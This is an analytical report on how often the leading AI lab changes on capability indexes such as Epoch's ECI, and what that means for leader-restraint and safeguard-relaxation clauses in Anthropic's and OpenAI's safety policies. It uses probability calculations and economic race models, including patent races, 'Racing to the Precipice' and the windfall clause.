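A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so a new result for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, through it, other models' scores. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model needs results from at least four benchmarks to receive a general score. Developers report some of the results themselves and may choose flattering ones. Epoch tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

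In the study's data, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.29 points, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-5.5 Pro's score. At 14 points a year, the lead equals about eight days of progress, while the interval around the score, from 158.43 to 170.30, equals about ten months.

Epoch's later scores reversed the order. In September, Fable 5 had 162.48 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.71, a difference of about 20 days. The 90% intervals were narrower, at roughly six points each, but still overlapped almost completely. In June, ProPakistani had reported another version, with Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160. Whether Anthropic took the lead on June 9 or later in the summer depends on which version one uses.

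Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is more likely to be better. Both scores depend on the same estimates of how hard the benchmarks are, so if Epoch has underestimated a benchmark's difficulty, it has probably underrated both models. In November Epoch adopted a statistical method that directly estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents this as one of the method's main benefits. Under this method, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, even though their October scores were equal. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. A three-point gap can therefore be good evidence of which model is ahead, at least when both have plenty of results.

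The new method has a weakness that matters most for leading models. In the formula above, no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so a perfect result could suggest unlimited capability. A common remedy is to replace 100% with a slightly lower number, but the capability estimate then depends on the number chosen. On a single benchmark, moving from 98% to 99.9% implies as large a gain in capability as moving from 50% to about 95%. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, a week after Fable 5.2 set its record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports near-perfect scores for the model on several tests, including 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

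The number of lead changes depends heavily on how large a margin counts. Epoch's September scores, which run to mid-August 2026, show nine changes of leading lab since GPT-4's release. If a rival's model must beat the leading lab's best model by at least one point to take the lead, the count falls to six, because Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 no longer qualify. With a two-point margin, the only changes are Google briefly taking the lead in late 2025 and OpenAI regaining it. With a three-point margin, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace, OpenAI leads for the whole period of almost three and a half years.

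These counts use only the central scores, so they are still subject to measurement error. They suggest that in many of the lead changes, rivals only roughly matched OpenAI. Fable 5.2's five-point margin, however, would count as a change of leader even under the strictest of these rules.

### When indexes disagree

The ECI averages many abilities, so a lab can lead overall but trail in the area a safety promise covers. In early September 2026, for example, OpenAI's Astra led the general ranking and set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics version of the index, but Lee found that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. Anthropic's leader-restraint clause refers to automating AI research, which none of these scores measures directly. Software engineering, where Anthropic led, is probably the closest.

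OpenAI did not lead even the overall ranking that week on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points on September 3, level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also led the company's index for coding agents, by 70 to 67. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a revised Intelligence Index with better sampling and more reliable grading, which put Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol but still second to Fable 5.1.

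If both companies had promised to be more careful while in the lead, each could have truthfully cited a reputable index that ranked the other first. Naming the index in the promise would avoid this problem, but the company would then be relying on a measure that someone else can revise.

The two labs were also close in a comparison on practical work. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.1 and Astra roughly tied for first, and that no model could reliably meet Epoch's standards for its own staff.

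Places below the top can change even faster. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in September, Google ranked seventh among the labs, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, ahead of every OpenAI model until GPT-6.2 Astra came out. This matters for promises that depend on all serious competitors, such as Anthropic's commitment to match rivals that have strong safety measures, because the set of competitors to consider can change while the leader stays the same. In November OpenAI was second overall but first in some areas. Artificial Analysis had GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 in robotics, by 79 to 75, and in building interactive 3D scenes.

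The lead changes even faster on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. According to Smith, an analysis by Arena found that since mid-2023 the average top model has stayed first for about 35 days. Most had left the top five within five months and the top ten within about seven. The comparable average for the ECI, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, is about 52 days. Like the ECI average, Arena's figure counts models rather than labs, so it includes cases in which a company overtook its own model. Votes are also an imperfect measure of ability, because a model can win them through its style without being more dangerous or more useful for research.

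Another common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, Fable 5.2 should have been able to handle tasks about twice as long as GPT-6 Astra could. But the two measures have not always moved together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, while progress on the time horizon became 40% faster in October of that year. A lead of a given number of months on one measure may therefore be longer or shorter on the other.

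### Models that labs have not released

The deployment lag can change the labs' apparent order if it differs between them. Suppose lab B's best internal model is two points better than lab A's, but B releases its models four months after completing them and A after one month. At 14 points a year, B's three extra months of delay are worth 3.5 points, so its best public model would be 1.5 points behind A's.

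Public gaps between labs can be misleading because they leave out models that are nearly ready for release. On June 8, 2026, Anthropic's best model on Epoch's general list was Opus 4.8, which was four points, or more than three months of progress, behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The next day Anthropic released Fable 5 and drew level or went ahead, depending on the version of the scores. Opus 4.8 had come out just 12 days before Fable 5, so Fable 5 must already have been close to completion while the public scores had Anthropic well behind.

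There is similar evidence about OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic set its record on November 9. That is far too short a time to train and test a frontier model, so OpenAI almost certainly had GPT-6.2 Astra in an advanced state when Anthropic set the record. During those eight days, Anthropic was four months ahead based on public models, but OpenAI was about to release a model better than its own best public one.

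Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, may be a larger omission from Epoch's September general scores. Those scores put OpenAI ahead throughout April and May, by as much as 5.8 points. On the Cyber ECI, the version of the index for cybersecurity, Mythos Preview scored 165 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 162. If Mythos Preview was as strong in general as it was in cybersecurity, Anthropic took the lead about two months earlier than the table shows. A single specialised score is weak evidence for this, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some Cyber ECI scores come from only a few tests.

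Staged releases also make the dates less certain. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 13 days before its public release. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access over the following days. Google's two periods in the lead lasted only about three weeks each, so counting from the first outside access could change their length substantially. Labs may also use a model internally before or alongside its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment.

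The companies know more about their own unreleased models than outsiders do. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has adapted Epoch's method for internal use, with data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because these benchmarks have few results in common with the public ones. OpenAI also has an in-house version, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers in its review of the system card.

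A lab can use such an index to compare its private models with its rivals' public ones, but not with the models its rivals have kept private. If two labs were exactly level, each with an internal model three months ahead of its latest release, each would measure itself as 3.5 points ahead of the other. A careful lab would allow for this, and would need to allow for more the longer its rivals keep models private. Rivals' private models also affect how safe it is for a leader to slow down.

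For a leader-restraint clause like Anthropic's, this uncertainty about rivals matters more than the number of past lead changes. In 2026, Anthropic erased a rival's seemingly substantial public lead of four or five points in less than seven weeks. Even a company months ahead on every public index would have trouble showing that its rivals are not about to catch up.

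## How often each kind of clause would apply

Frequent lead changes make a leader-restraint clause much less likely to apply and a company much more likely to lose its lead if it pauses. Their effect on relaxation clauses is less clear, because a company far behind can also release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast, because several of its inputs are assumptions.

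### The calculation

Suppose the time a leader stays ahead follows an exponential distribution. The chance of losing the lead is then the same every day, however long the leader has been in front. If the median lead is *m* days, the chance that a lead lasts at least *t* days is

2^(−*t*/*m*)

The frequent-change case uses a median lead of 49 days, roughly the median for leading models since early 2024 in Epoch AI's data. The stable case uses 352 days, the length of GPT-4's lead, though that is a single observation.

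Anthropic's leader-restraint clause requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If "soon" means within 180 days, the chance that no rival catches up in that time is 2^(−180/49), or 8%, when the lead changes often, and 2^(−180/352), or 70%, when it is stable.

If a leader paused for 90 days while its rivals continued at the same pace, its chance of still being in front would be 2^(−90/49), or 28%, with frequent lead changes and 2^(−90/352), or 84%, in the stable case.

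Even 70% confidence is hardly clear evidence. The company could be 90% sure of staying ahead for only 7 days if the lead changed often and 54 days if it was stable. A stable leader would therefore also need specific information about its rivals' progress before concluding that the clause applied.

For a relaxation clause, suppose each new leader has a 10% chance of releasing a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. For exponentially distributed leads, the average is the median divided by ln 2 (about 0.693), which is 71 days with frequent changes and 508 days in the stable case. That means an average of 5.16 new leaders a year with frequent changes and 0.72 in the stable case, so the clause would be triggered an average of 0.516 and 0.072 times a year, respectively. The chance of at least one trigger in a year is 1 − e^(−0.516), or 40%, with frequent changes and 1 − e^(−0.072), or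 7%, in the stable case. If there were exactly 5.16 new leaders every year, the 40% would rise slightly to 1 − 0.9^5.16, or 42%.

| | Median lead of 49 days | Median lead of 352 days |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stays ahead for 180 days | 8% | 70% |
| Leader keeps its lead through a 90-day pause | 28% | 84% |
| New leaders per year | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| At least one trigger for relaxation in a year | 40% | 7% |

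### Relaxations that are never reversed

A trigger's effect depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose every careless rival fixes or withdraws its model after six months, and the company that relaxed its safeguards then restores them. The company would have lower safeguards about 23% of the time with frequent lead changes and 4% of the time in the stable case. These shares would not grow over the years.

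A one-way relaxation stays in force after its cause ends, so the chance that a company has relaxed at least once can only rise over time.

| Chance that safeguards are lower | Median lead of 49 days | Median lead of 352 days |
|---|---|---|
| At any given time, if reversed after six months | 23% | 4% |
| After one year, if never reversed | 40% | 7% |
| After three years, if never reversed | 79% | 19% |
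| After five years, if never reversed | 92% | 30% |

If a company never restores the safeguards it lowers, a stable race therefore only delays when they are lowered. In this example, a rule for restoring safeguards helps more than a stable race. After five years, the stable leader has a 30% chance of having lower safeguards, compared with 23% for a company that faces frequent lead changes but always restores its safeguards.

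The table shows only whether a company has relaxed its safeguards, not by how much. OpenAI's clause requires the company to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival that triggered the relaxation. A second careless rival would therefore justify a further reduction only if its safeguards were weaker than the first one's. If the quality of careless rivals' safeguards varied at random, the second would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the worst so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Five triggers would lead to an average of 2.3 reductions (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5). Each new trigger would be less likely to cause a reduction, but nothing in the clause would reverse the earlier ones.

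### False triggers

A noisy ranking can make a clause start and stop applying to a lab even when the real leader hasn't changed. Epoch's scores put Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026. Epoch's study of past leads, which its newsletter announced on July 8, put Fable 5 behind, but it was ahead again by September. A clause that applied to whichever lab ranked first on the ECI would have passed from Anthropic to OpenAI and back, although no new model had taken the lead.

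The expected number of false switches depends on how close the labs are. Suppose an index updates every month, and each update independently has probability *p* of ranking lab A above lab B. Two successive updates disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* were 72%, the same as GPT-6 Astra's chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, successive updates would disagree 40% of the time. Twelve updates give 11 opportunities to switch, so the clause would switch labs between four and five times a year, almost as often as real lead changes would make it switch in the frequent-change case. If *p* were 99%, it would switch about once every five years.

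This probably overstates the problem for the ECI, because most of the evidence carries over from one update to the next, so errors tend to persist rather than change independently each month. A persistent error causes fewer switches, but it can leave the clause applying to the wrong company for longer.

Switching to a different index can change which lab ranks first, just as noise can. Nine days after Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks. GDPx includes tasks on AI self-improvement, so it is arguably more relevant to Anthropic's clause than a general index.

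Neither company's actual clause depends on a published ranking. A lucky benchmark score is unlikely to be enough to trigger Anthropic's duty to delay, but a rival's lucky score could help end it.

For OpenAI, the corresponding mistake would be wrongly concluding that a rival's safeguards were weaker than its own. If OpenAI assessed 15 rival models a year and had a 2% chance of making this mistake with each, the chance of at least one false trigger in a year would be 1 − 0.98^15, or 26%. The requirement to "rigorously confirm" the facts should reduce that risk, and it matters most for a one-way relaxation, since a single mistake could lower safeguards permanently.

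### Testing the assumptions

The 49-day median is for individual models, and labs lead for longer. Of the ten completed periods in which one lab led between February 2024 and November 2026, three (30%) lasted at least 180 days, compared with the 8% in the calculation. However, all three belonged to OpenAI, which stayed ahead partly by releasing better models, and a company that paused could not do that.

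A better test is how long each leading model would have stayed ahead of other labs' models if its developer had released nothing more. Epoch AI's scores allow this test for 15 models, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.4 Pro, leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, which lost its lead on the day it came out. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, would have led for 130 days, until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. The median lead would have been 72 days. Five of the 15 (33%) would have stayed ahead for at least 90 days, and only one (7%), OpenAI's o3, for at least 180. o3 qualifies only because xAI's Grok 4, which came out 84 days later, equalled its score without beating it.

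These results are close to the 28% and 8% in the calculation, though the agreement is partly luck. The 15 cases are not independent, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone overtook four of the models. The test also assumes that rivals would have released the same models on the same dates if the leader had paused, but they might have slowed down too.

Real leads are not memoryless either. With a 49-day median, an exponential distribution would put about a quarter of leads below 20 days and another quarter above 98 days. The actual leads of the same 15 models, measured until any lab released a better model, all lasted between 22 and 98 days. Developers need time to prepare a new model, so a new leader is probably less likely to lose its lead in the first three weeks than the calculation implies, and more likely to lose it after three months.

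The age of a lead matters for labs as well. Three of the ten lab leads lasted at least 180 days. But on a randomly chosen day during those ten leads, the leading lab had about a 5% chance of staying ahead for another 180 days, because the longest lead lasted 216 days. If a lead's age made no difference to how much longer it would last, the two figures would be about the same. A lab that has led for months should therefore not treat that as evidence that its lead will continue.

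The calculation also treats each new leader's safeguards as independent of the last one's. In practice, the same few labs keep retaking the lead, usually with similar policies, and companies may copy each other. Suppose instead that each year has a 20% chance of being lax, that half of new leaders are careless in a lax year, and that none are in other years. The average share of careless leaders is still 10%, but the chance of a trigger in a given year falls from 40% to 18% with frequent changes, and from 7% to 6% in the stable case. Correlation concentrates the triggers in lax years, which average 2.6 triggers each with frequent changes.

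Many new leading models also come from the lab that was already ahead, and a company cannot use its own release to justify relaxing its commitments. Other labs took the lead from OpenAI only five times between March 2024 and November 2026, or about 1.9 times a year. If 10% of those releases had been careless, the chance that a new leader would trigger OpenAI's clause would have been about 17% a year, less than half the original estimate.

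The most doubtful assumption is that only new leaders can trigger a relaxation. OpenAI's clause covers any developer with a sufficiently dangerous model. Between April 7 and June 16, 2026, Meta, xAI and four Chinese companies released nine models that scored about as high as OpenAI's GPT-5 or higher. None of them took the lead, and at least four had openly available weights.

If just ten models a year from such followers crossed OpenAI's threshold, each with the same 10% chance of lacking comparable safeguards, the annual chance of a trigger would be 78% with frequent lead changes and 66% in the stable case. The original chances were 40% and 7%, so the gap would shrink from 33 percentage points to 12. The number of companies that can build a model above the threshold matters much more than how often the lead changes.

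Labs behind the leader can also reach a fixed threshold, even if they never catch up. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones on the cybersecurity version of the ECI. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. If that delay continued, an open-weight model would match Astra by about spring 2027, whichever lab was leading by then. Such a model could justify a lasting relaxation of safety commitments.

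### Who is bound when the leader is stable

A stable race makes a leader-restraint clause more useful only if the stable leader has adopted one. If three labs are equally likely to lead and only one has such a clause, that lab will lead a third of the time on average, however often the lead changes. But the chance that it is in front and will stay there for 180 days is about 3% with frequent changes and 23% in the stable case. In a stable race, the clause could restrain the leader for a year or more, or apply to nobody for just as long.

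The past few years look more like the case in which the clause applies to nobody. Anthropic's clause would not have restrained OpenAI, which was ahead most of the time. None of Anthropic's completed leads would have been long enough for a 90-day pause, even if its models had been highly capable at the time.

Relaxation clauses don't depend on rank, but a stable leader would be under less competitive pressure to use one than a follower trying to catch up. The leader's own safeguards would then be especially important, because if they were weak, every other company could use them as an excuse to relax for as long as the leader stayed in front.

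## Models of a single race: close contests and clear leads

In economic models of a race, the danger depends mainly on how far ahead the leader is and what rivals know about the gap. Competitors usually have the most reason to race when they are level and know it. A clear lead lets the leader be more careful, though it can also tempt a follower that is not far behind to take risks. None of these models isolates the effect of how often the lead changes.

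### When a follower gives up

Economists first studied this problem in patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes the whole prize. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny lead can end such a race at the start.

In the simplest example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm pays a constant cost while it does research, and its chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to profit from trying, but not for two. One firm starts slightly earlier, so it always has more experience. If both continued, the early starter would be the first to have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. It would never quit after that, so the follower would have to. The follower foresees this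 and drops out immediately to save the expense. They call this ε-preemption, where ε (epsilon) is an arbitrarily small head start.

The follower quits because it can never become the favourite, even though discovery is partly random and it could have won by staying in. A follower with some chance of overtaking the leader may keep competing. Fudenberg and colleagues give two reasons why a follower might have that chance.

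A less experienced firm can overtake the leader when progress comes in jumps. Suppose a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on a patentable design. The less experienced firm might get lucky and make that invention first. It would then be more likely to win, and the former leader might quit. Both firms can therefore have reason to compete early on, even if the race would be unprofitable with two firms competing to the end.

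The other reason is that firms may learn late about each other's progress. In this version, the discovery takes a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It sees only what its rival had done by the end of the previous period, so a leader that takes one step may find that its rival has taken two and caught up.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 20. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If the leader always took one step, the follower could tie by taking two, which would be worth 50 − 20 = 30 on average. If the leader always took two steps, the follower could not catch up and would quit, and the leader would have spent 15 more than it needed to. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. The leader takes two steps 60% of the time and the follower quits 70% of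 the time. The follower's expected gain from trying to catch up is exactly zero (0.4 × 50 − 20).

Level firms both hurry if they are near enough to the finish. A larger prize makes a firm one step behind more likely to try, but a firm two or more steps behind always drops out, however large the prize.

If firms could see each other's progress twice as often, the largest gap at which a follower still competes would halve. With no delay, any lead would make a follower quit. By the same reasoning, deployment lag should keep more AI labs in the race, because a lab that is moderately behind can hope to catch up before the leader notices.

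AI labs have not behaved like the followers in the simplest example. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies kept releasing strong models in 2026 without taking the lead. The assumption that only one firm can profit probably fits AI badly, since followers have paying customers too. Followers may also expect progress to come in jumps.

### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

A follower may stay in the race but try less hard than the leader. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled races in which luck affects progress and competitors respond to each other as the race unfolds. In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

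Suppose, for example, that the first firm to finish two stages wins 100. If both have finished one stage, each has an even chance of winning and expects to spend 20 on the second, so being level is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each firm. The table compares the value of a firm's position if it makes the next breakthrough with the value if its rival does, ignoring any later spending by a firm that is already ahead.

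| Position | This firm succeeds next | Its rival succeeds next | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, with one stage left | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One stage ahead | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| One stage behind | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The next breakthrough matters most when the firms are level, because it decides the race. It matters less to a follower than to a leader, because it only brings the follower level with the leader, in a contest that is expensive for both.

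Luck is important to these results. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) presents an earlier model without luck, in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Otherwise, competition changes the winner's behaviour only in the first stage.

If leaders try harder than followers, a small lead tends to grow, which economists call increasing dominance. If followers try harder, the lead tends to alternate, which they call action-reaction. OpenAI's three periods of six or seven months in front look more like increasing dominance, while the rapid lead changes between June and November 2026 look more like action-reaction. But benchmark scores measure results rather than effort, and a lab can also gain or lose the lead through luck or the timing of a release.

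Experiments suggest that competitive position affects effort and safety differently. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players made the most effort on average. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that falling behind encouraged unsafe choices.

### Races without a finish line

Competition between AI companies has so far been more like a contest to stay ahead than a patent race, which ends when someone wins. A lab earns more while it leads and can lose the lead at any time. Johannes Hörner modelled this kind of contest in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004). Two firms repeatedly choose between high and low effort, and luck determines how much progress each makes. Effort can be highest when one firm is ahead. A firm that is well ahead may work hard to discourage its rival, and a firm that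 is behind may work hard to stop the leader from becoming uncatchable.

Philippe Aghion and his co-authors developed models of step-by-step innovation, in which a follower must catch up with the leader before it can overtake. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), they examine the effect of fiercer competition between level firms. It can increase innovation by these firms, because they earn little while level and so have a strong reason to pull ahead. It can also reduce innovation by followers, who have less reason to catch up when their reward would be a place in that same competition.

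These two effects can change the typical gap without changing how often the lead changes hands. Suppose two firms are always either level or one step apart. In a mild competition, each firm succeeds about once a year when they are level, so one pulls ahead after half a year on average, and the follower then takes an average of a year to catch up. In a fierce competition, each firm succeeds twice a year when they are level, so one pulls ahead after an average of three months, but the follower takes 15 months to catch up. Both cycles last 18 months on average, and a different firm takes the lead in half of them, so the lead changes hands about once every three years in either competition. However, the firms are level 33% of the time in the mild competition and only 17% in the fierce one.

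Whether a race has a finish line, and how near it is, also affects safety. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race in which developers earn a small benefit at each step and a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers skip precautions, so they move faster and spend less, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

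In one version, each step is worth 4 and the final prize is worth 10,000. If the race has 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so speed matters much more than the benefit from each step. If it has a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 per step. Unsafe development dominates the short race unless a setback is very likely, while safe strategies do much better in the long one.

In the short race, if unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, developers as a group do better when everyone is safe, as long as the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers end up unsafe even though they would all do better by being safe. Han and colleagues found much the same dilemma when they let a setback harm other developers too.

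On this account, a lab that expects a decisive breakthrough soon has more reason to cut corners than one that expects years of competition, regardless of which is ahead. Anthropic's leader-restraint clause applies only when a model that greatly speeds up AI research exists or is close. A company might well regard such a model as the decisive breakthrough, so the clause could apply just when the company has more reason to cut corners.

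### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that links a leader's safety directly to the size of its lead. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

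A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a successful AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second-best by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning in that way would be worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It is not worth overtaking if

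*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*. Any higher level would give the follower a reason to skimp on safety and overtake.

Suppose dropping all precautions would save a team ten months, and enmity is 0.8. A leader with a one-month lead has a gap of 0.1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and has an 87.5% chance of causing a disaster. With a six-month lead, it chooses 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the risk falls to 25%. With a lead of eight months or more, it takes full precautions. The model leaves out laws, reputations and customers who dislike dangerous products, so these percentages are not forecasts.

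In this model, a leader with a large enough gap takes full precautions out of self-interest, even if it has promised nothing. A leader with a small gap takes few precautions, and a leader-restraint clause that requires a clear lead would not apply to it. The clause would be most useful when a company is well ahead but underestimates the danger or wants to turn its lead into profit quickly.

Requiring the leader to remain safer than its rival, as OpenAI's relaxation clause does, doesn't help much either. In the example with a one-month lead, the follower would have to reduce its safety to 0.025 to catch up. The leader's safety of 0.125 is five times as high but still leads to disaster most of the time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach such a result gradually, with each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

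Lower enmity makes the same lead safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a pledge by every company to donate part of its profits from AI if they were enormous, so that the losers would mind less who won. Suppose the winner gives away 80%, and companies value the donated money half as much as their own profits. Winning is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and a rival's win is worth 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44. The effective enmity falls from 0.8 to (0.6 − 0.44)/0.6, or about 0.27. A leader with a one-month lead would raise its safety level from 0.125 to 0.375, and a lead of just under three months would be enough for full precautions.

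Bova and colleagues also found that companies rarely had reason to withdraw from a pledge to share the prize, even after learning each other's capabilities. If this is right, such a pledge should survive a lead change better than a promise to slow down, since a company that falls behind would benefit from the pledge if its rival won. The pledge still depends on the winner paying, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with enormous profits might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

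### When everyone knows the ranking

The formula Δ/*e* assumes capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues compared this with two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even its own. They drew the teams' capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

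| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge cannot tell whether the race is close, so it chooses a moderate level of safety or, in the first row, full precautions. When all capabilities are public, teams that turn out to be close reduce their precautions sharply. Even so, in the last row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, the race is safer when everyone knows all the capabilities than when each team knows only its own.

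Extra teams make the race more dangerous partly by narrowing the lead. With capabilities drawn this way, the average gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. When μ is 2, the gap falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. If capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. They added a measure of decisiveness, *m*, which is how reliably better performance leads to victory. If one state's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, is better by *d*, its chance of winning is

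1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, rather than enmity. Suppose two equally capable states take the same precautions, and one of them then reduces its safety level by 0.1. With a decisiveness of 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to only 52%. With a decisiveness of 50, it rises to 99%. Cutting corners is much more tempting in the second case, which is why more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

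In this model, revealing capabilities leads states that are far apart in capability to compete less, but leads states that are close to cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, the benefit of discovering large gaps outweighs the harm of discovering small ones.

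Public rankings of AI labs can therefore have both good and bad effects. They can show a leader that it is clearly ahead, but they can also show labs in a close race that a small shortcut might put them in front. These models do not cover information about rivals' safeguards.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then partly a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed, so each side has less reason to contribute. This version fits frontier AI better than a race in which only the winner deploys, since labs in second or third place also release powerful models.

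### When the follower takes the risks

A follower may behave more dangerously than the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states whose knowledge of a risky technology grows over time. Each state can deploy the technology early or wait until it understands the dangers better. The effect of a closer race depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the follower is.

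If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower deploys the risky technology only if it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. If the states are very hostile and the follower is not far behind, it may cut corners on safety because that is its only real chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the follower can compete without cutting corners. A modest lead can therefore be more dangerous than either a tie or a large lead.

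*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a related point about states that could build superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four outcomes are possible:

- Both states race. This is most likely when they are nearly level and do not consider a catastrophe costly enough to outweigh the fear of losing.
- Both prefer a joint pause but would race if they expected the other to, as in the assurance game.
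- The frontrunner pauses and the follower races.
- Both pause regardless of what the other does.

The outcome in which only the frontrunner pauses most closely resembles a leader-restraint clause in operation. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway and has much to lose from a catastrophe, so it can be careful. The follower sees a chance to overtake it during the pause. A clause that binds only the leader doesn't stop the follower from taking that gamble, and the leader's duty to hold back may end just as the gamble succeeds.

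In this model, a pause is more attractive when it is less certain that anyone can build superintelligence, because sprinting might achieve nothing. It is also more attractive when the winner gains a smaller advantage. The choice between a complete pause and a race with a fixed 15% risk is crude, though. A real company could slow down slightly, delay a release or improve one safeguard, and its rivals might not respond to such a small step the way they would to a pause.

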